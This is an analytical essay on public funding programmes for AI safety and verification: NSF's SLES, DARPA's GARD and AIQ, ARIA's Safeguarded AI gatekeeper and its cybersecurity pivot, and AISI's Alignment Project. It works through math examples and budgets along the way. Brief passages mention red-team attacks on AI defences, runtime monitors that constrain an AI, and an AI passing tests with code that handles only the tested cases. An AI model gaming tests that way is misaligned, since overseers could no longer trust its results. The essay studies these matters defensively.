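The main weakness of this evidence on safety is that none of the outcomes measures it. Howell and colleagues count a later military contract as adoption, but the contract need not be for the technology the award funded. Anduril's sales don't measure how often its drones misidentify a target. A patent shows that an invention is new, and venture capital shows that investors expect growth. A firm with a dangerous product could do well on every row of the table, while a firm that proved an existing product safe might not appear in it.

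### AI policies in 42 countries

In *Innovation Policies and Inventors' Productivity*, Liu, Moshirian and colleagues studied AI policy with similar measures. They used language models and human checkers to pick out national AI policies from an OECD database, and identified about 1.57 million AI patent filings from 2006 to 2019. They compared inventors' records before and after their country's first AI policy with the records of inventors in countries that did not yet have one.

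These policies are called "mission-oriented" because they support risky research on a chosen technology, but many of their stated goals concern national rank. South Korea wanted to become a top-three digital competitor by 2030, and Britain wanted to be an "AI superpower". Such goals don't identify a problem to solve, so most of these policies are closer to competitiveness-driven funding.

After a policy began, the share of an inventor's patents that were novel rose by 2.8 percentage points, or about 11 per cent. A patent counted as novel if no other patent filed in the same year closely resembled it. Inventors filed about 9 per cent fewer AI patents than expected from the comparison group, and each patent received about 30 per cent fewer citations from other patents. Output still grew, but more slowly than elsewhere. Eight years after the policy, inventors were producing more patents in the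 most-cited 1 per cent. The authors interpret this as a shift towards riskier work that pays off late. This is plausible because novel patents were more likely both to go uncited and to become breakthroughs.

Policies that set legal and ethical guidance, most of them European, were associated with less novelty and fewer patents. Liu and colleagues suspect that standardised guidance limits inventors' freedom, though they say the question needs more research. Even if they are right, this does not show that the guidance failed, because it was meant to promote trustworthy AI and the study measured only invention. If guidance persuades a company to spend a year testing its product for dangerous errors instead of developing a new one, the company files fewer patents, but its users may be safer. The patent filings studied also end in 2019, before companies began selling today's large general-purpose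 models.

### Safety that no customer buys

Open calls worked well for the Air Force because firms had a product and were looking for another buyer. A safety property that no customer pays for does not fit that pattern. The Air Force also scored commercial potential as one of its three criteria, so a proposal without a likely buyer would be at a disadvantage.

Suppose that a firm has time for one of two projects and is equally likely to win an award with either. A marketable product would earn *m* after costs. A safety project would cost *c* and earn nothing. Under an open call with an award of *A*, the firm proposes the safety project only if

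*A* − *c* > *A* + *m*.

The award appears on both sides and cancels out, so a bigger award doesn't help. Under a call that pays only for safety, the firm compares *A* − *c* with the *m* it could earn without an award, and applies if

*A* > *m* + *c*.

If the product would earn $200,000 and the safety project would cost $100,000, an open call never attracts the safety project, whatever the size of the award, but a safety call attracts it once the award exceeds $300,000. Some real firms would propose safety work because their founders care about it, but an open call doesn't increase their number.

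This calculation leaves out the cost of moving to an unfamiliar subject. Kyle Myers estimated that cost for biomedical scientists in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), using data on targeted grants from the US National Institutes of Health. He found that even a small change of direction takes substantial extra money, but that this cost may be offset because more productive scientists pursue the targeted grants. The findings probably carry over to drone makers. A funder that wants experts in another field to work on safety should expect to pay more than the project itself costs, and it will get better value from people whose skills are already close.

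The poor results for narrow Air Force topics don't necessarily count against such targeted calls, because Howell and colleagues measured a topic's narrowness by how similar its proposals were. A call can set a strict requirement and still attract very different proposals. For example, a call for a battery pack that does not catch fire when pierced by a nail leaves chemists free to change the electrolyte and engineers free to separate the cells. The call for a replacement for silver paint already specified the kind of solution, which left firms less to invent.

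ARPA-E's focused programmes each have a stated goal and several competing ways to reach it, but they lack a single large buyer like the Air Force. The National Academies listed this as one of the main differences between ARPA-E and DARPA, whose natural customer is the Department of Defense. For reactors, NRC licensing partly fills the gap.

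## DARPA and NSF funding for reliable machine learning

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of university research in computer science, mostly lets researchers propose their own projects, as the Air Force does in its open calls. Its ordinary AI grants therefore give an idea of how much safety research academics propose when the funder does not specifically ask for it. NSF and DARPA have also run programmes that specifically ask for safety research.

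### Safety research in ordinary grants

In *Trust Issues*, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) estimated how much of NSF's AI money went to "trustworthy AI". FAS searched the grants of NSF's computer science directorate by keyword for fiscal years 2018 to 2022, found about 1,000 a year, and drew 100 at random from each year. Its analysts read the titles and abstracts of these 500 grants, set aside those that were not about AI, and sorted the rest by purpose. For example, a project to break a record on an image-recognition test counted as capabilities. Trustworthy AI covered robustness (whether a system keeps working in unfamiliar or hostile conditions), interpretability (why a model gives a particular output), fairness and privacy.

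These four areas received 10 to 15 per cent of the money each year, with no upward or downward trend. Robustness got about 6 per cent, and interpretability and fairness about 2 per cent each. Privacy grew from under 1 per cent in 2018 to 5 or 6 per cent in 2022, for reasons FAS could not determine. Including projects for which trustworthiness was only a secondary aim raises the total to about 18 per cent.

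FAS warned that these figures are neither exact nor conclusive, because the categories are vague and the analysts had to use their judgement. The sample was also small. If half of the 100 grants drawn in a year were about AI, a true share of 12 per cent could easily appear as anything from 3 to 21 per cent, so the analysis could have missed a moderate rise over five years. The analysts also classified grants by what researchers intended to do, so a robustness grant counted whether or not it led to a bound that an outsider could check.

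Still, the study offers no evidence that official support for trustworthy AI led to much funding. National AI strategies named trustworthiness as a crucial objective in 2016 and 2019, but NSF's programmes devoted to it totalled about $20 million a year, compared with nearly $800 million for AI research as a whole. FAS recommended more funding calls on specific problems.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

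One of those dedicated programmes was Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES), which NSF opened in February 2023 with two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. It had $20 million for two rounds of grants. Open Philanthropy, which treats advanced AI as a potential source of serious risk, recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme. NSF planned to divide the $20 million among about 18 projects, whereas DARPA had spent nearly that much on a single HACMS team.

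NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* call (2023) required all applicants to define precisely what safety meant for their system, identify the assumptions about its surroundings, and provide a technique for establishing how far the system met that definition. These three requirements correspond to the safety specification, world model and verifier that any guarantee needs. Applicants also had to validate the technique through simulation, prototyping and work on real systems. NSF said it would return larger proposals without review if they did not include an experiment on an actual learning system.

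NSF also ruled out projects that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better accuracy, which excluded most capability research. It ruled out defence against attackers too, so SLES covered safety but not security. NSF conceded that guarantees for all possible inputs may be "difficult, if not impossible". Researchers would often have to test against systematically generated data from realistic but pessimistic conditions instead, much as reactor engineers use pessimistic values for quantities they cannot determine precisely.

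The weak point in NSF's approach was that each team defined success and planned its own validation. The results are therefore hard to compare, and a team could choose a property it expected to achieve. DARPA had defined success for the HACMS teams and hired a red team to check whether they achieved it.

NSF announced 11 awards worth $10.9 million, most of them for work on machines that move or control something. The University of Virginia proposed to generate rare but realistic traffic scenarios that make self-driving software fail, and then to improve the software. Princeton planned a supervisor that monitors a robot and intervenes when necessary. Only two projects, one at Harvard and one shared by UCLA and the University of Illinois, dealt mainly with AI that generates content.

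NSF ran SLES for only two rounds, in 2023 and 2024, and now lists it as archived. In February 2025, grant holders and other researchers met at a University of Pennsylvania workshop organised by the computer scientist Rajeev Alur. The workshop's report, *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), called for research that treats safety as a main design goal, and argued that government should pay for it because companies find it difficult to make money from safety. NSF still supports related work through broader calls. One of these, described in CPS-VO's *NSF Solicitation Seeks Proposals to Advance Future Cyber-Physical Systems Research*, includes formal verification among several themes. NSF has also joined DARPA in AI Forge, a 2026 effort that NSF expects to advance AI capabilities for national security.

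### Why learned behaviour is hard to specify

The seL4 developers could specify what a scheduler should do before anyone wrote it. People turn to machine learning mostly where they cannot do this. Nobody has a formula that picks out every image of a pedestrian, so engineers collect examples and let a program find a pattern. The examples are a partial specification because they give the right answer only for the images in the collection. A verifier who wants to prove that a car always recognises pedestrians therefore has no complete specification to check the car's software against.

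Engineers can avoid the problem by specifying the behaviour of the whole machine, for example that a drone must not hit the ceiling. This is easy to state, but whether it holds depends on what the drone's camera sees, so a proof needs a mathematical description of the camera's possible images. Engineers can instead specify a narrower property of the learned component, such as that small changes to an image must not change its label. According to the *Science of Safe AI* report, such specifications usually limit how much each pixel or the whole image can change, but in practice trouble comes from rain, fog or someone altering the scene.

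Safety also depends on the setting. The workshop's participants noted that a robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of a person who needs care. They thought that a model which gives the right answer for the wrong reason should count as unsafe, but testing answers alone cannot detect this. Monitoring a system in use helps only partly. On the road, for example, there is usually no independent record of whether the object ahead was a pedestrian.

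Learned systems may also change after release. Michael Littman, an NSF official, told Federal News Network that SLES was about software that stays safe as it adapts to new data. A system that keeps learning can change its behaviour every day without anyone editing its code. The seL4 developers have to repair their proof when they change their code, but they know when they have changed it.

### A bound on how far an output can move

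When researchers do manage to write a property down, mathematics can sometimes guarantee it. One tool is Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a function's output can change. Take a classifier that is looking at a stop sign, and write *g*(*x*) for its score for "stop sign" minus its highest score for any other label. The classifier gives the right answer as long as *g* is above zero. Suppose that for any two images *x* and *x*′

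|*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x*′)| ≤ *L* · ‖*x* − *x*′‖,

where *L* is a fixed number. If *g*(*x*) = *m* for the original image, an alteration *δ* can lower *g* by at most *L* · ‖*δ*‖. The label therefore cannot change while

‖*δ*‖ < *m*/*L*.

An engineer can find a value for *L* by going through the network layer by layer. A simple network alternates between multiplying its input by a matrix and replacing negative numbers with zero. The replacement never moves two points further apart, and each matrix stretches distances by at most a known factor, so the product of the factors is a valid *L*. If two layers stretch distances by factors of at most 2 and 1.5, *L* is 3. If *m* is 0.6, no alteration smaller than 0.2 can change the answer. If an attacker finds an alteration of size 0.5 that does change it, the smallest alteration that can do so is between 0.2 and 0.5.

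This method works poorly for deep networks. Fifty layers that each stretch distances by a factor of at most 1.2 give an *L* of about 9,100, and the guaranteed limit shrinks to less than 0.0001. The network is probably far less sensitive than that, since the worst directions for successive layers rarely line up, but the proof does not show this. The standard attention step in language models has no finite *L* unless its inputs are bounded.

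Randomised smoothing avoids the calculation. The engineer adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the network on each and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and the winning answer has probability at least *p*, no alteration smaller than *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*) can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With *σ* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9, the limit is 0.32. The method requires no knowledge of the network's internals and works on networks of any size, but it needs thousands of runs per image, and the noise makes the classifier less accurate.

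*Controllable AI* (2026), an article on steering generative models, explains why such certificates are worth the effort. A benchmark measures typical behaviour on a fixed set of questions, which developers can game. A certificate does not depend on which inputs users happen to choose, and its conditions show when it can fail. The article acknowledges that existing certificates cover only a single feature or layer and that the next step is to certify a whole system.

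Guarantees are harder still for text, because nobody has a good measure of distance between sentences. Changing "10 mg" to "100 mg" in a question about a medicine adds only one character but should change the answer. The answer should stay the same if the question is only reworded to be more polite, even though nearly every word changes. A guarantee for a chatbot therefore needs some definition of "the same question", which is the same kind of problem as defining a pedestrian.

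### Explainable AI, Assured Autonomy and GARD

DARPA began looking for properties of learned systems before NSF opened SLES. Its Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, funded models that could give reasons for their decisions without losing much accuracy. One team, at Oregon State University, set out to translate a neural network's decisions into sentences and pictures. Researchers tested the explanations by asking people to judge a system's decisions or predict what it would do next. In a 2021 retrospective, the programme's managers reported that users preferred systems that explained themselves, but that explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. These findings concern users, and an explanation can persuade people while misdescribing what the network did, so the programme did not produce a property of the systems that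 outsiders could verify.

Assured Autonomy, which began in 2018, was closer to HACMS. DARPA wanted evidence that vehicles with learned components would stay safe, partly from proofs during design and partly from monitors that run during operation. One test case was a Boeing network that estimates from a camera image how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centre line. The requirement to stay near the centre line is easy to state, but nobody can list every image the camera might take. Stanford researchers studying the taxiing problem in 2021 trained a second network to generate runway images for any position of the aircraft, then verified the two networks together. Their proof covers only the images the second network can produce, which may differ from those a real camera would take, for example on a wet evening.

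DARPA's programme on attacks against AI systems, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), started in 2020. Some teams developed theory and defences, and others attacked the defences on a shared testing platform. The attackers knew how each defence worked, a severe test that many published defences had failed. DARPA handed the results to the Pentagon's central AI office in 2024. The programme's main products for outsiders were probably the testing tools it released publicly. It did not lead to a general guarantee of robustness. In 2025, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still found that quantitative methods could not give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced systems.

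Like HACMS, all three programmes had a named problem and a military user, but unlike HACMS they had no equivalent of seL4 to build on. This supports the earlier suspicion that HACMS owed much of its success to the state of its field. A mission-oriented programme can require a proof, but researchers will take much longer to produce one if they do not yet agree on how to state the theorem.

### The AIQ call

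DARPA took up this more basic question in Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), announced in May 2024. *Creating the AIQ Test* (DARPA, 2024) contrasted AI with bridges and jets, which engineers can build reliably because they have mathematics that describes the physical world. Developers test AI mainly with quizzes like those people give each other. But a chatbot that answers a question correctly may get it wrong when it is reworded, so its score is little guide to how it will do on other questions. Patrick Shafto, the programme manager, said the key was generalisation, meaning how a model does on untested questions. DARPA wanted mathematics that would predict when an ability will appear and when it will fail.

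The call for proposals, DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), divides the problem into three levels.

| Level | What a theory should predict | How DARPA planned to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Specific problems | A model's score on questions held back from the theory | The prediction should be within 5 per cent of the measured value |
| Classes of problems | Responses across a whole ability, type of problem or subject | The share of responses predicted correctly |
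| Natural classes | Which kind of model suits a given class of problems | Whether the theory picks the model that performs best |

At the first level, evaluators might test whether a theory can predict a model's score on 50 arithmetic questions from its results on 950 others. The second level includes combinations of abilities, such as whether a model that can read a table and calculate percentages can also answer a question that needs both. The third level starts with a class of problems and involves predicting which model suits it. DARPA's example was whether Llama or Phi-2, two openly available language models, would do better at logical reasoning. Some of the mathematics might make such predictions possible before anyone trains the model.

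The 5 per cent standard is demanding if it means 5 per cent of the measured value. A prediction of 80 would fail the standard for a model that scores 76, and the prediction for a model that scores 2 would have to lie between 1.9 and 2.1.

However, the standard measures how well researchers can predict a model and sets no limit on how badly the model may behave. A theory passes if it correctly predicts that a model will give dangerous medical advice 30 per cent of the time. Buyers would then know the error rate *α* and could refuse the product, which no customer of Strategic Computing could have done, but someone else has to decide what rate is acceptable.

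DARPA had mixed motives for the call, as it does for most of its programmes. It wrote that AI would enhance the Pentagon's competitive edge, and also that the military has to reduce the probability and consequences of failure. A theory for picking the best model for a task would help capability research as much as safety. But the competitive motive did not weaken the tests, because a commander who wants an advantage from AI also needs to know when it will fail.

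### Theorists and testers

DARPA kept the people who make predictions apart from the people who check them. Applicants could join a theory team, led by specialists such as mathematicians or statisticians, or an evaluation team with experience of testing AI. No organisation could do both, even as a subcontractor. The theory teams deliver software that makes predictions, and the evaluators test it on large models with help from a separate government team. Nobody was assigned to do this kind of evaluation in Strategic Computing, and the SLES grant holders did their own.

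The separation is incomplete because DARPA pays both sides and told them to work closely together. This matters less than it did for the HACMS red team, whose findings depended on the attackers' skill and effort. Here the result comes from comparing a numerical prediction with a measured score, and outsiders can repeat that comparison if teams published their software under open licences, as DARPA strongly encouraged.

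The evaluators had to work on open models, but the goal was to learn about closed ones. According to HigherGov's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, DARPA wants to assess a model without access to its internals, and open models help because commercial ones have a similar design. Evaluators would also "close" open models by training them further, so that the published version no longer matches them exactly. If this works, a regulator could eventually check a commercial model without the developer's help.

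Kitware, a software company, won the evaluation contract. According to HigherGov, which tracks federal contracts, the contract drew 13 bids and was worth up to $3.7 million over three years. SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025) records a separate $1.77 million contract with SRI International, a research institute in California. DARPA had told applicants to plan for a January 2025 start, but it signed both contracts in May. The first of two 18-month phases, which covers specific problems and classes of problems, would therefore end around November 2026. The second covers architectures and combinations of abilities.

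### Results in 2025 and 2026

Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (December 2025) describes the company's testing software, MAGNET, which compares the theorists' predictions with the behaviour of current, full-scale models and generates unusually difficult questions from outside the usual subjects. Kitware also proposed "evaluation cards", which record what someone claims about a system and under what constraints, and which the company calls a contract between developers and evaluators. Fixing the claim before the test would make it harder to lower a target quietly afterwards, as an ARPA-E manager could.

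A more striking result came in November 2026 from Stanford University, where AIQ supported one of nine authors, Percy Liang. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues tried to predict how well a large model would do from tests on small ones. Small models often score almost zero on hard problems, which leaves no trend to extend. The researchers therefore gave the models hints, for example by showing them part of a worked solution. Accuracy then rose smoothly, both with more help and with more computing power used in training. In simplified form, their law is

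accuracy = *s*(*β*₁*C* + *β*₂*H* + *β*₃), where *s*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here *C* is the logarithm of the computing power, *H* is the amount of help, and the researchers fit the three *β*s to the small models' results. If *β*₁ were 1.5 and *β*₂ were 5, showing another 30 per cent of the solution would help as much as using ten times the computing power. To forecast a large model's score without hints, the researchers enter its *C* and set *H* to zero.

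Van Adrichem and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using a version in which a stronger model helps to choose each word. They forecast the largest model's score of 25.9 per cent to within 3 points, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The standard method's forecast was 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

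This is a real advance in prediction, and the paper suggests that safety teams could use it to anticipate when larger models will acquire dangerous abilities. But the law is a curve that fitted well, with no proof that it will keep fitting, so it is not the mathematical guarantee that DARPA asked for. An error of 3 points is about 12 per cent of a score of 25.9, though forecasting a much larger model's score is harder than predicting results on held-back questions. Testers would need worked solutions or a stronger model to produce the hints, and for a dangerous ability both may be unavailable or unsafe to handle. The paper also says developers will probably use such forecasts to choose designs that score higher, which is capability research.

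DARPA also funds work on guarantees in the stricter sense. The University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award* describes a project with New York University that aims to keep a language model's answers stable when someone rephrases a question, partly through a form of smoothing. The team also wants to learn what helps models handle unfamiliar tasks and to protect them from inputs designed to trick them.

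Any guarantee will need users, and DARPA's *AIQ* names two partners, the Department of Defense and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency. But the Pentagon's demand for careful testing may be falling. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, pointed out that the department had halved its independent office for operational testing. In AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, she read the cut as a sign that the department wanted to adopt AI faster, without the checks it had used since the 1980s. She also doubted that the commercial models it was buying would meet the usual standards for critical military systems.

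## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme, in 2024. It wanted an AI to act only after a machine had checked a proof that the risk of harm was below an agreed limit. This was stricter than DARPA's AIQ, which pays researchers to predict how often a model will fail and leaves buyers to decide what failure rate they can accept. ARIA has since cancelled its planned demonstrations of proof-checked AI and moved the programme towards proof tools and cybersecurity.

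Parliament created ARIA in 2022, largely on DARPA's model, with programme directors who act like DARPA's programme managers. ARIA expects its programmes to bring large social and economic returns, and it normally requires more than half of a project's work to be done in Britain, so its motives include competitiveness. Its chief executive is now Kathleen Fisher, who was the first manager of DARPA's HACMS programme.

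### The gatekeeper

David Dalrymple, the programme's first director and lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, pointed out in *Safeguarded AI* (2024) that an evaluation puts a finite set of questions to a model, and that a red team tries only the attacks it can think of. Testers who find a problem know the model is unsafe, but they learn little from finding none, because users can word their requests differently or build the model into a larger program. He therefore wanted a guarantee that covered every starting condition in an infinite family of plausible ones.

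His proposal was a "gatekeeper", a system that stands between a powerful AI and the world and keeps the AI within an agreed specification. Advanced AI would do most of the work of building one. It would help experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a specification of what counts as safe, search for proofs, and train a controller whose behaviour is easy to verify. People would audit the model and the specification, and a simple, formally verified program would check the proofs, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found them.

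### A proof for a power-grid controller

Dalrymple suggested balancing an electricity grid as one application. In a much simplified example, a power station fails and leaves supply 5 units short of demand. Each minute, an AI controller decides how much power to draw from batteries and reserve plants. According to the world model, the controller's usual action shrinks the shortfall by one unit with probability 0.8, but changes in weather and demand make it grow by one unit with probability 0.2. The emergency ends when the shortfall reaches zero. If it reaches 15 units first, automatic equipment starts to cut off customers. The specification requires the probability of such a blackout to be at most one in a million.

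The proof needs a function that acts as a danger score. Write *k* for the shortfall and let

*V*(*k*) = 4ᵏ⁻¹⁵.

The score is 1 at a blackout and smaller everywhere else. One extra unit of shortfall multiplies it by 4, and one unit less divides it by 4. Its average value a minute later is therefore

0.2 × 4*V*(*k*) + 0.8 × *V*(*k*)/4 = *V*(*k*).

The score does not rise on average, is never negative, and equals 1 at a blackout. The probability of a blackout therefore cannot exceed the starting score, because otherwise the average score at the end of the emergency would be higher than the starting score. The starting score is *V*(5) = 4⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576, which meets the specification.

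Engineers can verify a controller once, before deployment, or check each action as the controller proposes it. For example, a controller might propose using fewer batteries to save money, which would make the shortfall grow with probability 0.3. The average score would then rise to 1.375 times its present value, so the gatekeeper would reject the action and hand over to a backup controller, which might cost more to run but would have stronger guarantees.

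The proof is only as reliable as the world model. If the probability of growth is 0.2 in the model but 0.3 in reality, the checker will accept every usual action, yet the real risk of a blackout will be about 1 in 4,900, roughly 200 times the limit. Dalrymple therefore wanted teams of people to audit the model and monitors to compare it with incoming data while the system was running.

Real grids have far too many variables for anyone to guess a function like *V*. The AI would have to find one, possibly by training a neural network to serve as the score. Checking the function is much easier than finding it.

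Dalrymple's example of a specification bounded the probability that the AI injures someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. This avoids blaming the AI for accidents it didn't cause. On a power grid, however, doing nothing would cause blackouts, so engineers would have to compare the AI with something else, such as the current human operators.

### A safety plan that depended on profit

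Dalrymple hoped that a successful demonstration would make governments and companies willing to use superhuman AI only inside systems with such guarantees. He thought they might agree to this if they expected the technology to take less than 15 years to develop and to earn more than 5 per cent of what unconstrained AI could earn in the meantime. He illustrated this with a simple game theory model, using assumed figures. If people expect 30 years of research and 3 per cent of the value, nobody wants the agreement. With 13 years and 6 per cent, each party does best by cooperating as long as the others do. The plan therefore joined the two kinds of funding, because its safety mission could succeed only if safe systems were also commercially attractive.

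The programme therefore had three technical areas, each of which had to address an objection. ARIA has since renumbered them, which makes its documents confusing to compare.

| Area in the 2024 plan | Objection it had to answer | Position since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TA1, Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Larger, with a new name: TA1, Tooling |
| TA2, Machine Learning | A provably safe AI could not compete economically | Cancelled |
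| TA3, Applications | Nobody would use such an AI | Now TA2, Applications, starting with cybersecurity |

"TA2" thus means machine learning in a document from 2025 and applications in one from late 2026.

For machine learning, ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation with strong security and governance. It first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, according to its calls page, *Safeguarded AI*. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that ARIA chose nine research teams for applications. One of these teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how the chains operate.

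### Two cancellations

In 2025 ARIA stopped the machine-learning competition shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained why in an interview published that November, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the abilities ARIA was about to fund. He told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not reject every applicant. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive at the time agreed on a call soon afterwards.

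Early in 2026 ARIA also cancelled the next stage of the applications work, in which teams would have used AI systems with safety guarantees on physical infrastructure. Existing projects could run to their planned end. ARIA had wanted to show a way of deploying AI that was much less risky than a general-purpose chat service. On the programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*, it explained that rapid progress had falsified its hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper protects people from an AI only if the AI's operator installs one, so it does nothing to stop an attacker who uses an openly available model. ARIA therefore decided to strengthen the systems that such an attacker would target.

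Dalrymple then became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, took over as director. The new plan, published in May 2026, moved the £18 million to the proof tools. Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had "become less likely", and that the programme would instead try to make society more resilient. It is due to finish at the end of 2027.

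### AI-assisted proof

The new plan relies on AI to make formal verification much less laborious. Most of the work on the seL4 kernel went into its proofs, and AI is good at searching for proofs. A 2025 benchmark that ARIA cites asked language models to write programs for 12,504 specifications and prove that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in a language called Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. The benchmark used off-the-shelf models, which supports Dalrymple's view that ARIA did not need to train its own.

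A proof is also harder to fake than a test result, because it has to cover every possible input, while an AI can pass a hundred tests with code that handles only those hundred cases. The remaining risk is a wrong specification, since the checker will still accept a proof of the wrong statement. People therefore have to read specifications more carefully as proofs become easier to produce.

Ammann's tools are meant to help with both jobs. One is a database that many AI agents could use in parallel, which would accept a theorem only with a valid proof. Another is an interface that shows people the assumptions and unusual cases they need to judge. ARIA also funds work on the underlying mathematics. Its *Funded projects* page lists an active project at the University of Birmingham on supermartingale certificates, the general form of the danger score in the grid example. Ammann's plan also raises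 a practical problem for regulators, who need a way to confirm that a proof applies to the exact version of the system they are assessing.

### The 2026 cybersecurity call

On 20 May 2026 ARIA invited applications for £20 million of work on verified security software. Its call, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offered three to six "blue teams" about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build components and prove their main security properties. ARIA ruled out vague or inflated claims of assurance and projects with no plausible route to use.

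One suggested target was the control software for a private network built on WireGuard, a widely used program for encrypted connections. This software decides which devices may connect to what. For every device *d* and resource *r*, the team would have to prove that

if *d* can reach *r*, then the access policy permits *d* to reach *r*,

and that this remains true whenever someone adds a device, replaces a key or withdraws permission. The proof would have to hold against an attacker who tampers with messages or has already taken over one legitimate device. It would assume that WireGuard's encryption works and that whoever issues the devices' identities is trustworthy.

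ARIA also set aside £2 million to £3 million for one red team to attack the components that blue teams build and verify, because a specification can be incomplete and a threat model can miss a real line of attack. No organisation may serve on both a blue team and the red team. In each eight-week cycle, a blue team builds and verifies a component for six weeks while the red team watches. The red team then attacks it for one week, and in the last week the blue team studies the report and agrees a new target with ARIA. Blue teams must publish their specifications and proofs so that anyone can check them. The red team's reports will be the "credible external record" ARIA wants only if ARIA publishes them too.

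This is one of the strictest testing arrangements of any AI funding call, but it has two weaknesses. Attackers have little time, with one week per cycle to attack several systems, whereas DARPA's attackers spent six weeks on a single HACMS vehicle. Teams may also change their target every eight weeks, which lets them take on harder problems as AI improves but could also let a struggling team switch to an easier one. ARIA has to approve each new target, so preventing such switches depends on how firmly its staff refuse them.

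ARIA has since funded eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Eight awards of the announced size would use almost all of the budget of £20 million or more, but ARIA is still taking proposals in quarterly batches, so it has probably made smaller awards or increased the budget.

Even complete success would leave much of the problem unsolved, because the call covers only attacks that exploit flaws in code. ARIA estimates that these attacks account for 30 to 40 per cent of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. The call excludes attacks that rely on deceived employees, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers or physical side channels.

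### What the programme has left open

Ammann lists several questions that the programme has yet to answer: how fast AI-assisted proof will spread from cybersecurity to other kinds of engineering, whether ARIA should open another call for applications in 2027, who will maintain the free tools after the funding ends, and how verified components can reach paying users without losing the evidence that makes them trustworthy.

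Ammann's most important open question is whether AI will remain useful and reasonably steerable through 2030 while it helps to write models and specifications. The method depends on this, although it does not require anyone to trust an AI's proofs. A subtly misleading world model would be much harder to catch than a bad proof, because no checker can compare a model with the real world.

### Good management or a narrower goal

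There is a case that ARIA managed the programme well. Before paying the £18 million main award, it stopped a competition whose purpose had largely disappeared. Ergas found that British officials in earlier decades were reluctant to stop failing projects, and ARPA-E ended only about 6 per cent of its projects early. ARIA also explained its decision in public and kept the original thesis online, so outsiders can see what changed. The cancelled organisation would have kept much of its research private by default, whereas the tools that replaced it are open-source or permissively licensed. In the cybersecurity call, ARIA also addressed more of a sceptic's questions than it had in the 2024 plan, by specifying the kind of property to be shown, the evidence for it and an outside tester.

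However, the property being verified has changed. In 2024 ARIA wanted to bound the harm an AI might do while running something in the physical world. In 2026 it is mostly paying for proofs about ordinary software that AI helps to write. A verified firewall can keep out an attacker whether or not the attacker uses AI, but it gives no assurance about how an AI would run a power grid. Progress in general-purpose models doesn't provide that assurance either. These models may learn to write proofs without ARIA's help, but companies have less reason to show that a provably safe controller can match an ordinary one, which was the main purpose of the cancelled stage.

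Cancelling the machine-learning award therefore looks like good management, but cancelling the physical demonstrations looks more like narrowing the goal. ARIA cancelled the demonstrations because it decided they would help too little and too late against AI that anyone could obtain, not because it had found them infeasible. That may well be right, but it leaves unanswered the objection that nobody would use a provably safe AI. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices. A funding call in 2027 would leave those teams only a few months unless ARIA extends the programme.

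### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, funds safety research differently. Its Alignment Project supports work on making AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control. AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists two broad questions that applicants can choose between: how to prevent an AI from acting dangerously even if it tries to, and how to design an AI that does not try. AISI sets no common test, target or deadline for answering them.

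The project opened in July 2025 with over £15 million. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 and, in February 2026, announced 60 awards from a fund that had grown to £27 million. The awards range from £50,000 to £1 million and average about £450,000, about a sixth of a cybersecurity award from ARIA.

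OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and the other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and ARIA. Contributing gives the companies most able to use the results a reason to follow them, but it also means that frontier developers are helping to pay for research into the faults of their own products. Expert reviewers assessed the full proposals, which should limit the companies' influence over the choice of projects. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government justified the project partly on grounds of competitiveness, arguing that trust would speed the adoption of AI and bring jobs, and that the awards confirmed Britain as a world leader.

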